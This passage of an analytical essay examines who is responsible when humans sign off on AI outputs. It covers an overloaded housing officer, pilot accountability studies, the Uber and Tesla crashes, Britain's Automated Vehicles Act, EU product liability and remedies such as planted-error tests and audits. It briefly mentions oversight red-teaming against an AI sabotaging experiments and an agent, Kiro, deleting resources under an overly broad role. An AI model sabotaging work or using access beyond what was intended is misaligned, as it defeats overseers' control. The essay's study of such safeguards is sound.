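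To be held responsible, the city needs control and knowledge, just as a person would. Printing its name on the letter is not enough. The city already controls the number of letters, the number of officers and the choice of software. To have knowledge, it has to record how long reviews take and how many decisions turn out to be wrong. A city that avoids collecting those figures should not be able to plead ignorance, because it could easily have found out.

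A particular manager should also be able to speak for the city if the family asks why one officer had 200 letters, and should have the power to reopen the case. Otherwise "the city is responsible" means only that many people contributed and none of them will explain. Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can deserve blame as a person does, but a city doesn't need feelings to give reasons, pay compensation or cut a workload. Individual managers can still deserve blame for their own carelessness.

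### Signing as a guarantee

A better argument for holding the signer responsible does not depend on fault. A parent who guarantees a student's rent has done nothing wrong when the student stops paying, but the landlord can still collect from the parent. Perhaps a reviewer's signature works the same way, as a voluntary promise to answer for the result, whoever caused it.

Guaranteeing a machine's work can't make a person blameworthy for its errors. Champagne says that he and Ryan Tonkens have argued that a person can accept blame in advance for what a robot does. But to blame someone is to hold that they did something wrong without a good excuse, and a promise can't turn a machine's later error into the promiser's wrongdoing. The promise can only give the person new duties. If they then refuse to explain or to pay, they are to blame for breaking their word.

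Answerability without fault, which Baum and colleagues call strict moral answerability, makes better sense. The word "strict" comes from offences that a court can punish without proof of intention or negligence. Someone whose role is to guard against a kind of harm owes an explanation when it happens, even if they did everything right. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid, and that they have no such opportunity when a harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues reply that the person had an opportunity earlier, when they could take precautions against that type of harm.

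On this account, people are answerable because of their role, and a signature mainly shows the public who holds that role. The officer also has less to answer for than the city, because there were few precautions the officer could take beyond choosing which letters to check and reporting the overload. The officer can fairly be asked about those precautions, but only the city can explain why there was just one officer.

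Liability without fault is harder to justify because it can ruin someone. Rent guarantees seem fair because they meet conditions that sign-off often doesn't. The maker of the eye-screening device accepted liability for wrong results, and it comes much closer to meeting those conditions.

| | Parent who guarantees rent | Maker of the eye-screening device | Housing officer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
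| Could refuse | Yes | Yes | Only by risking the job |
| Knew how much they might owe | Yes, from the lease | Roughly, from the device's error rates | No |
| Could reduce the risk | A little, by helping the student | Yes, by improving or withdrawing the device | For 48 letters a day |
| Could pay | Usually, or the landlord would not accept them | Yes, through insurance | No |

About 3.3 wrong letters a day get past the officer. If each does $5,000 of damage, the officer would be guaranteeing some $16,600 a day, or $3.7 million over 220 working days, which no employee could pay.

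Whether the city has a financial reason to hire enough officers depends on who pays for the errors. If an officer's time costs $50 an hour, a ten-minute check costs about $8. On the same figures, 2 percent of letters are wrong and a check finds 70 percent of those errors, so each check has a 1.4 percent chance of catching an error and prevents $70 of damage on average. A city that had to pay for its mistakes would save money by hiring four more officers. If the loss falls on the officer or the family instead, the city saves $1,600 a day in wages by not hiring those four.

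A signer who undertakes responsibility for work can therefore be answerable and liable for it without being blameworthy, provided they were free to refuse, knew roughly what they were taking on, and had the means to do it. Digital Diagnostics meets those conditions. The hobbyist meets them for answerability, because they are able to explain and fix a patch. The housing officer meets almost none of them. The usual legal rule that employers pay for their employees' mistakes at work partly reflects this, but it does not stop the city from dismissing the officer.

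It also matters what statement the reviewer signs. A reviewer can honestly sign "I will answer for this letter" even if nobody has read it. But signing "I have reviewed this letter" without looking at it is dishonest and wrong, and calling the signature a guarantee does not excuse it.

### Whether accountability makes people check

Requiring reviewers to sign off might be useful, even when it is unfair, if it makes them more careful. In a 1998 study of accountability, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. The researchers made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, which made no significant difference. But pilots in either group who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. That may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

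In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task and varied what they were accountable for. Students who were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions, or for their overall performance, made fewer errors from trusting the automation. So accountability can help, depending on what people are accountable for. Cigna's monthly scorecards, by contrast, counted how many cases its doctors cleared.

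People in those experiments had other instruments to check the automation against. Accountability can't help as much when a reviewer lacks the time to check. If fear of blame raised the housing officer's detection rate from 70 to 90 percent, the chance of stopping any given error would rise only from 17 to 22 percent, because the officer would still check just 48 letters.

How responsible people feel is also a poor guide to how much control they had. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, supervisors who could select only one action felt less responsible, less knowledgeable and less causally involved than the others, although nobody in any group could have prevented the final crash.

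People who could choose between two actions felt about as responsible as those who could choose among six. A deployer could therefore make its reviewers feel more responsible by adding a second button, without giving them any more control. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to do this. Supervisors who were offered only one action refused it more often than the other groups refused theirs, but only 22 times in 700 decisions.

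Jurors may judge reviewers largely by the AI system's record. In the Brown University experiment on the radiologist who missed a brain bleed, most mock jurors sided with the patient when an AI system had flagged the bleed. When the system had missed it too, which is closer to a reviewer approving a wrong output, about half did, much the same as when no AI was involved. That fell to about a third when jurors also learned that the system rarely missed a bleed.

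A reviewer who fears being sued may therefore be safest agreeing with a system that has a good record, even when they have doubts. This could undo much of the benefit of making reviewers accountable. The participants read a short story rather than hearing a trial, and the story left out how many scans the radiologist had to read that day, so the experiment can't show whether jurors would excuse a reviewer who had no time to look.

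## Should the law draw a bright line between assistance and autonomy?

When a reviewer misses an error, a jury has to judge afterwards how much the reviewer could have done. A bright line between assistance and autonomy would settle much of that question in advance. Under the proposal, a system counts as assistance only if someone can show that its reviewers catch errors under their normal working conditions. Otherwise it counts as autonomous, even if a person approves every output, and the developer or deployer is responsible for the harm.

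To apply that rule, a court would need to know the minimum share of errors that reviewers must stop. In the model of the housing officer's day, one officer stops about 17 percent of wrong letters, while five officers who check every letter stop 70 percent. If the law set the minimum at 50 percent, the same software would count as autonomous with one officer and as assistance with five. The test would also have to limit how many correct letters reviewers reject, because an officer who rejected every second letter unread would stop half of the errors.

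The test should measure what competent reviewers catch when they make a reasonable effort. Otherwise, a lawyer who never looks up citations could point to a catch rate of zero and claim that the AI system was autonomous. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, any competent lawyer could have found the false citations within minutes, so the AI would count as assistance and the lawyers would remain responsible. A hobbyist who signs a kernel patch sets the conditions of review, so they would be responsible for the patch as the system's deployer even if the system counted as autonomous.

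If a system counted as autonomous, its reviewers would face liability or discipline only if they had been dishonest or reckless. The developer and the deployer would have to share the remaining liability, most sensibly according to what each controlled. In the housing case, the contractor would be responsible for how the software reads payslips and the city for the workload.

### What a line would achieve

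A bright line would give people clear notice. Currently, the city can describe its letters as human decisions, and the families have no reason to doubt it. Under the proposal, a city without test results would have to tell families that a machine had decided. The officer would also know that guaranteeing 200 letters a day was not part of the job.

A bright line would also protect people whose supervision could not realistically work. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian crossing the road. As Chiodo and colleagues recount, the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, then spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying them because nobody had programmed it to recognise jaywalkers. It warned the human operator 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is roughly human reaction time. The operator had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at a phone,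 after 19 minutes in which the car had needed no help. The operator, not Uber, faced all of the criminal liability.

An operator who watches a phone deserves some blame, and an attentive one might have braked in time. But Uber relied on a person to stay alert while doing nothing, which people do badly. Under the proposal, Uber would have had to show that its operators still noticed hazards after a long, uneventful drive, or else be held responsible for the crash.

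The third benefit is that a city would no longer gain by calling one overworked officer a safeguard. If it had to pay for its wrong letters, it would save money by hiring four more officers, who would prevent more than $10,000 of damage a day for $1,600 in wages.

### The step from Level 2 to Level 3

Road vehicles are the best working model, because engineers and legislators have already had to decide when a person stops driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the person has to supervise constantly. From Level 3 up, the system does all the driving while it is on.

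NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, summarises Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor". At Level 3 the system drives, and the person must be available to take over on request. According to a handout from PAVE (2026), a public education campaign on automated vehicles, people using a Level 2 feature are driving even with their feet off the pedals, while people using a Level 3 feature are not, even in the driver's seat.

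Sign-off mostly resembles Level 2, because the officer has to find the wrong letters without the software flagging them. At something like Level 3, a housing department's software would issue most letters itself and pass, say, 40 uncertain cases a day to the officer, who would have time to check them. The officer would be responsible for those 40 and the city for the other 160.

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* attaches legal consequences to a similar line. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no person is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can travel this way safely and legally, and the safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A carmaker therefore can't get authorisation for a feature that is safe only while somebody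 watches the road.

The Act calls the person in the driver's seat the *user-in-charge* while an authorised feature is driving. That person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives, such as speeding. The immunity even covers an offence just after they take over, if the vehicle caused it and they drove as well as a careful and competent driver would. They lose it in four situations:

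- The vehicle has asked them to take control, and the time it allowed for this has run out.
- They walk away from the vehicle while it is illegally parked.
- The offence is failing to pay a toll or charge.
- They use the feature where it is not authorised, knowing that someone has tampered with the equipment to make this possible.

The handover rules protect the user from a warning like Uber's. As far as is reasonably practicable, the vehicle must give a person enough time to prepare, keep driving safely in the meantime, and cope if nobody responds. If the vehicle fails to cope as required, the user keeps the immunity even after the time runs out.

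The Act also requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that takes on general responsibility for keeping the vehicle up to standard and must be in good financial standing. *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a guide by the law firm CMS, notes that the Act restricts how companies market automated and other vehicles, which should make it harder to sell a Level 2 car as self-driving. The authorisation scheme was not yet in force in May 2026. Carrilho, writing for the website Net Zero Compare, reports that the government aims for full implementation in 2027.

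This is a bright line, but it depends on evidence about the machine, whereas the proposal depends on evidence about the reviewer. In Britain the person remains responsible until the vehicle has proved that it needs no supervision. Under the proposal, the person would become responsible only once someone had proved that supervision works. The law needs both kinds of evidence:

| | Reviewers catch most errors | Reviewers miss most errors |
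| --- | --- | --- |
| System is safe enough alone | Either arrangement can work | An organisation answers, as under the British Act |
| System is not safe enough alone | Genuine assistance | Nobody should use it for serious decisions |

The proposal would treat both cases in the right-hand column as autonomy. A company that could afford the damages could therefore keep using a dangerous system with helpless reviewers, as long as it stopped calling them a safeguard. For uses that can kill people, the law would also need a safety standard for the system.

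### A jury that split the fault

The Level 2 label does not determine who pays after a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

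Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee would usually be described as fully responsible for driving. But a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Reuters' *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025) reports that jurors set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share at $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

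The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to make sure they paid attention. They also criticised the name Autopilot. These complaints all concern the conditions of supervision, which the maker sets and the driver can't change.

Business groups supporting Tesla reply in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that McGee was pressing the accelerator and so had overridden the system. They add that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that camera monitoring of drivers was not yet standard. The point about the accelerator is a good one, because overriding a system is more than failing to supervise it. But it can still be reasonable to expect a rare feature from a company that sells a system drivers tend to over-rely on.

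In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

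If the verdict stands, it is evidence that courts can hold a manufacturer liable in proportion to its fault without a bright line. Under a strict version of the proposal, Tesla would have been liable for the entire crash unless it proved that drivers reliably catch Autopilot's mistakes, even though McGee was probably more at fault. An exception for reckless supervisors would fix this, but courts would then have to weigh the person's conduct, which the line was supposed to avoid.

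Splitting fault helps the supervisors themselves much less. Marquette University Law School points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67 percent at fault would have recovered nothing from Tesla.

### Why the line would be hard to hold

Human involvement comes in degrees, and Chiodo and colleagues define three forms of it by what the person can change. In trivial monitoring, the person can only stop the process or let it finish. In endpoint action, the machine does its part and the person completes the job, for instance by choosing among routes a navigation program has found. In involved interaction, the person and the machine go back and forth without a fixed limit, and each answer the person gives can change what the machine does next.

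An officer who can only approve or reject letters is doing trivial monitoring, even with plenty of time, and is much less able to notice an odd payslip than one who works through a family's income with the software, question by question. If both arrangements passed the test, the law would treat them alike.

Chiodo and colleagues also argue that the closer the involvement, the harder it is to tell whose contribution caused a mistake. The line would then make reviewers responsible in the arrangements where the cause is hardest to trace. They are wary of holding the reviewer solely liable in any of the three arrangements, and suggest courts could learn from English asbestos cases. In 2006 the House of Lords held employers liable in proportion to how long each had exposed a worker, even though nobody could prove which employer's asbestos had caused the cancer. (Parliament soon went further and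 made each employer liable for the full amount in mesothelioma cases.) A similar rule would let the evicted family claim from the city and its contractor without first proving which of them caused the error.

The same tool can also fall on either side of the line. Utah's prescription system would change category between phases without any change to the software. A company that sells letter-drafting software to 300 cities can't know how many officers each will employ, and a city that moved four of its five officers to other work would immediately have an autonomous system. The British Act avoids this problem because each authorisation specifies where a feature may drive and how a person switches it on, but most office software has no such switch.

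Firms would also tailor their oversight to the legal line. A city could plant easy errors, test its officers in a quiet week, or hire just enough of them to reach 50 percent. Others might prefer the autonomous category. The city gains by hiring officers only if families claim compensation. If just 5 percent do, the share of patients whom Cigna expected to appeal, four more officers would save the city about $530 a day and cost it $1,600. Even the first officer would save it only about $170 a day and cost $400, so the price on pretended oversight would make it cheapest for the city to dismiss its only officer and admit that its letters were automated.

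Reviewers' ability also changes over time, so a test result would go out of date. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers, and were then worse at detecting even obvious mistakes when those systems later made them. In *The Supervision Paradox*, Naito (2026) suggests a reason specific to generated text. Reviewers have to compare it with their own sense of good work, which gradually adapts to the AI's style. Naito offers a theory rather than new data, but it would explain why attentive reviewers can still miss mistakes.

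Improving a system could also make it autonomous in law. As errors became rarer, reviewers might grow less watchful and catch a smaller share of them. The catch rate could then fall below the line even though the public was safer than before.

Staff turnover also matters, because a test with experienced staff shows little about how a reviewer will perform on their third day. Chiodo and colleagues recount an example involving an alarm system that did not use AI. When fire broke out at Notre-Dame in Paris in 2019, the employee who received the alarm was on his third day in the job, and the guard he sent went up to the wrong attic. More than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

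### What the reviewer is there to do

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He found that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require, so the policies give governments cover to use flawed or controversial algorithms and protect vendors and agencies from accountability.

The proposal partly answers Green, because it would require evidence that review works, which Green also wants. But a good catch rate could still legitimise a bad system. If the test's designers count a one-off bonus as regular income, as the housing software does, they will not plant it as an error, and officers could pass with a 90 percent catch rate while approving unjust refusals. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and then submit the justification to public review. Doing this for every office tool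 would be slow, but it seems proportionate for a system that can leave families without homes.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to fix a machine's weaknesses without deciding what that person's role is. The person may be there to correct errors, give reasons, treat someone with dignity, slow a process down, or take responsibility. Each role calls for different conditions. For example, an officer who explains refusals to families needs time to talk to them and the power to reopen a case, but does not need to read every letter first.

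A line based on catching errors covers only the reviewer's role in correcting the AI's work. The city might conclude that an officer who fails the test has no purpose, although families may still need someone to speak to. Reviewers could also catch enough errors to pass and still make the overall results worse by overturning good answers. A statute that required the reviewer's role to be named, and then tested whether the person could perform it, would deal with both problems better than a single threshold.

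### Making the organisation answer either way

The law could instead hold organisations liable regardless of how automated the decision was. Financial regulators seem to be moving in this direction. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board think retaining overall accountability is more important.

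California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, takes a small step towards this. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new liability, so the injured person still has to prove negligence or another ground for the claim. Defendants can still present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

That last point limits how much the law helps reviewers, because a company that can no longer blame the machine can still blame the person who signed. Cigna said its doctors made the decisions, and Amazon attributed its outages to user error, so the bill would not have affected either argument. It would matter more for a company like Doctronic once doctors no longer approve the renewals beforehand.

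The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. When deciding whether a product is defective, the court considers how people can reasonably be expected to use it. If reviewers predictably skim the output, an instruction to check everything may not protect the maker from liability.

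The directive also covers damage caused jointly by a defect and a third party's mistake, such as a driver or reviewer missing something. The maker still owes the victim full compensation but can try to recover some of it from the third party. Under that rule, a defect in the Tesla would have made the company liable for the whole $129 million, though the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

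However, the directive mainly covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so it would give the family nothing for the rent support that the city refused, and Cigna's patients nothing for their bills. It is also aimed at manufacturers rather than deployers, so the contractor might have to pay if its defective product injured someone, but the city would not have to pay for giving one officer 200 letters.

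### Measuring and limiting review

Planted errors would supply the evidence that the bright line needs, but they are useful even without such a line. Airports already test their staff this way, with X-ray machines that insert images of fictional weapons into pictures of real bags and record whether the screener notices. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal for AI laboratories by Chan and colleagues, called oversight red-teaming, which tests whether a laboratory's safeguards would catch an AI system trying to sabotage experiments.

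In the housing department, the city could hide 50 wrong letters among the 4,400 that go out in a month, and stop them before they reached anyone. One officer would check about 12 of the 50 and catch about eight. That would show that the true catch rate was almost certainly below 30 percent. The result would also document the workload and make it hard for the manager to claim ignorance.

Such a test shows only whether reviewers catch the kinds of errors it includes. Utah's doctors might catch every dangerous drug interaction in the chatbot's notes but miss every kidney problem the notes left out, so a useful test would include both. At Butler Snow, planting a few false citations in partners' drafts would have shown, well before a court found out, that junior lawyers were not checking the citations.

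Caps on workload are simpler. Naito proposes hard limits on daily cases, a ban on approving cases in batches, and regular changes of task. The housing officer could then approve only 48 letters a day, and a Cigna medical director, at five minutes per claim, could deny at most 96 a day instead of thousands. A regulator could enforce such a limit by checking time records, without judging individual decisions.

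A cap guarantees only the opportunity to check. It would not have helped the participants in the heart-sound experiment, who had plenty of time. Regulators would also need a fair estimate of how long each kind of check takes, and deployers would press for a low one. If the city kept one officer and obeyed the cap, 152 families a day would wait for an answer. A better rule would let the software approve clear cases by itself and apply the cap to refusals, which do the most damage when they are wrong.

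Naito goes further and argues that better AI can't make up for growing output, because some errors always remain and expected losses therefore grow without limit. This doesn't follow, because the expected loss is the number of outputs multiplied by the error rate and the damage per error. If output doubles while the error rate falls by three quarters, the loss halves. Limits on output make most sense where errors do great damage and the error rate is unknown or has stopped falling. Stanford Law School asks the practical question of who would review the additional decisions if use of a system grew a hundredfold.

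### Asking people to explain the work

Large pieces of work need a different test, because a team can't usefully count the errors in a new software system. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits*, in which independent experts test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. The auditors choose a component or an experiment, study it, and give the team an oral exam at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

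Each important aspect of the work must have at least one person who can explain it. The team needs to understand the design, the code and the process in depth, but nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can. The auditors assess what the team understood when it approved the work, so studying the night before the audit should not help. If the team fails, the laboratory must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team has filled the gap in its understanding. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release.

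A few random audits can detect a widespread problem. If a team would fail on a quarter of its work, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of including at least one failure. If it would fail on only 5 percent, a 99 percent chance takes 90 audits.

Bodkin and colleagues recognise that audits could turn into scapegoating, so they would bar managers from punishing individuals for a failure. The delay would penalise the company instead. This sensibly connects responsibility with control, because the company decides how much AI-written work each person has to follow. But auditors who depend on the laboratories for access or income may be lenient with them, and the idea still needs to be tested in a real laboratory.

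An audit might well have helped at Amazon before the December outage, because asking what Kiro had permission to delete could have exposed the role that was broader than expected. An audit would help less with mistakes people make despite understanding their work, such as the race condition in Torvalds's patch.

A small audit could also expose review that happens in name only. If an auditor picked five of the previous day's letters and asked the officer to explain each, the auditor would have a 99.9 percent chance of picking at least one the officer had never checked. People forget routine cases, so the officer would need short notes on the letters they did check.

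STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted a lighter form of the idea for 2027. Its programme committee requires a video of an author explaining each submitted paper (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). Authors may use AI, but one of them has to show in public that they can explain the result. A video is easy to make and should expose obvious ignorance. However, viewers can't ask a recorded author follow-up questions, and the author could be reading out an AI-written explanation. An author may also be able to explain a proof that is incorrect.

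A similar rule might have stopped the hobbyist who sends a kernel patch without understanding it, but it would not have helped with the housing officer, who could explain the rules on rent support without having opened the file.

### Which cases each rule would have changed

| Rule | Cases it would probably have changed | Cases it would have left much the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bright line based on catching errors | Housing department, Cigna, Uber | *Johnson*, the hobbyist's patch |
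| California's AB 316 | A company that blames the AI itself | Cigna, Amazon |
| EU product liability | A patient injured by a defective renewal system | Housing department, Cigna, Amazon |
| Planted errors | Housing department, Cigna, Utah's first phase, *Johnson* | The hobbyist's patch |
| Workload caps | Housing department, Cigna | Amazon, *Johnson* |
| Comprehension audits | Perhaps Amazon in December | Cigna, *Johnson* |
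| Video explanations | The hobbyist's patch | Housing department, Cigna |

A bright line is much easier to justify for some purposes than for others. Compensation should not depend on it, because a family loses as much from a wrong letter that an officer skimmed as from one that no officer saw. A threshold would also give the city a reason to do just enough checking to cross it. If the city owed compensation in both cases, and families could claim it easily, every additional error the city caught would save it money.

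A line is more useful for deciding what an organisation may tell the public and when it may punish a reviewer. To write "an officer has reviewed your case", a city would need recent evidence that its officers catch errors at their actual workload. Without that evidence, it would have to write that the decision was automated and explain how to reach someone with the power to change it. It could not discipline an officer for missing an error that the workload made unrealistic to find. Some cities would still aim for the bare minimum, but this would only allow them to say that an officer had reviewed the case, and they would still be liable for their mistakes.
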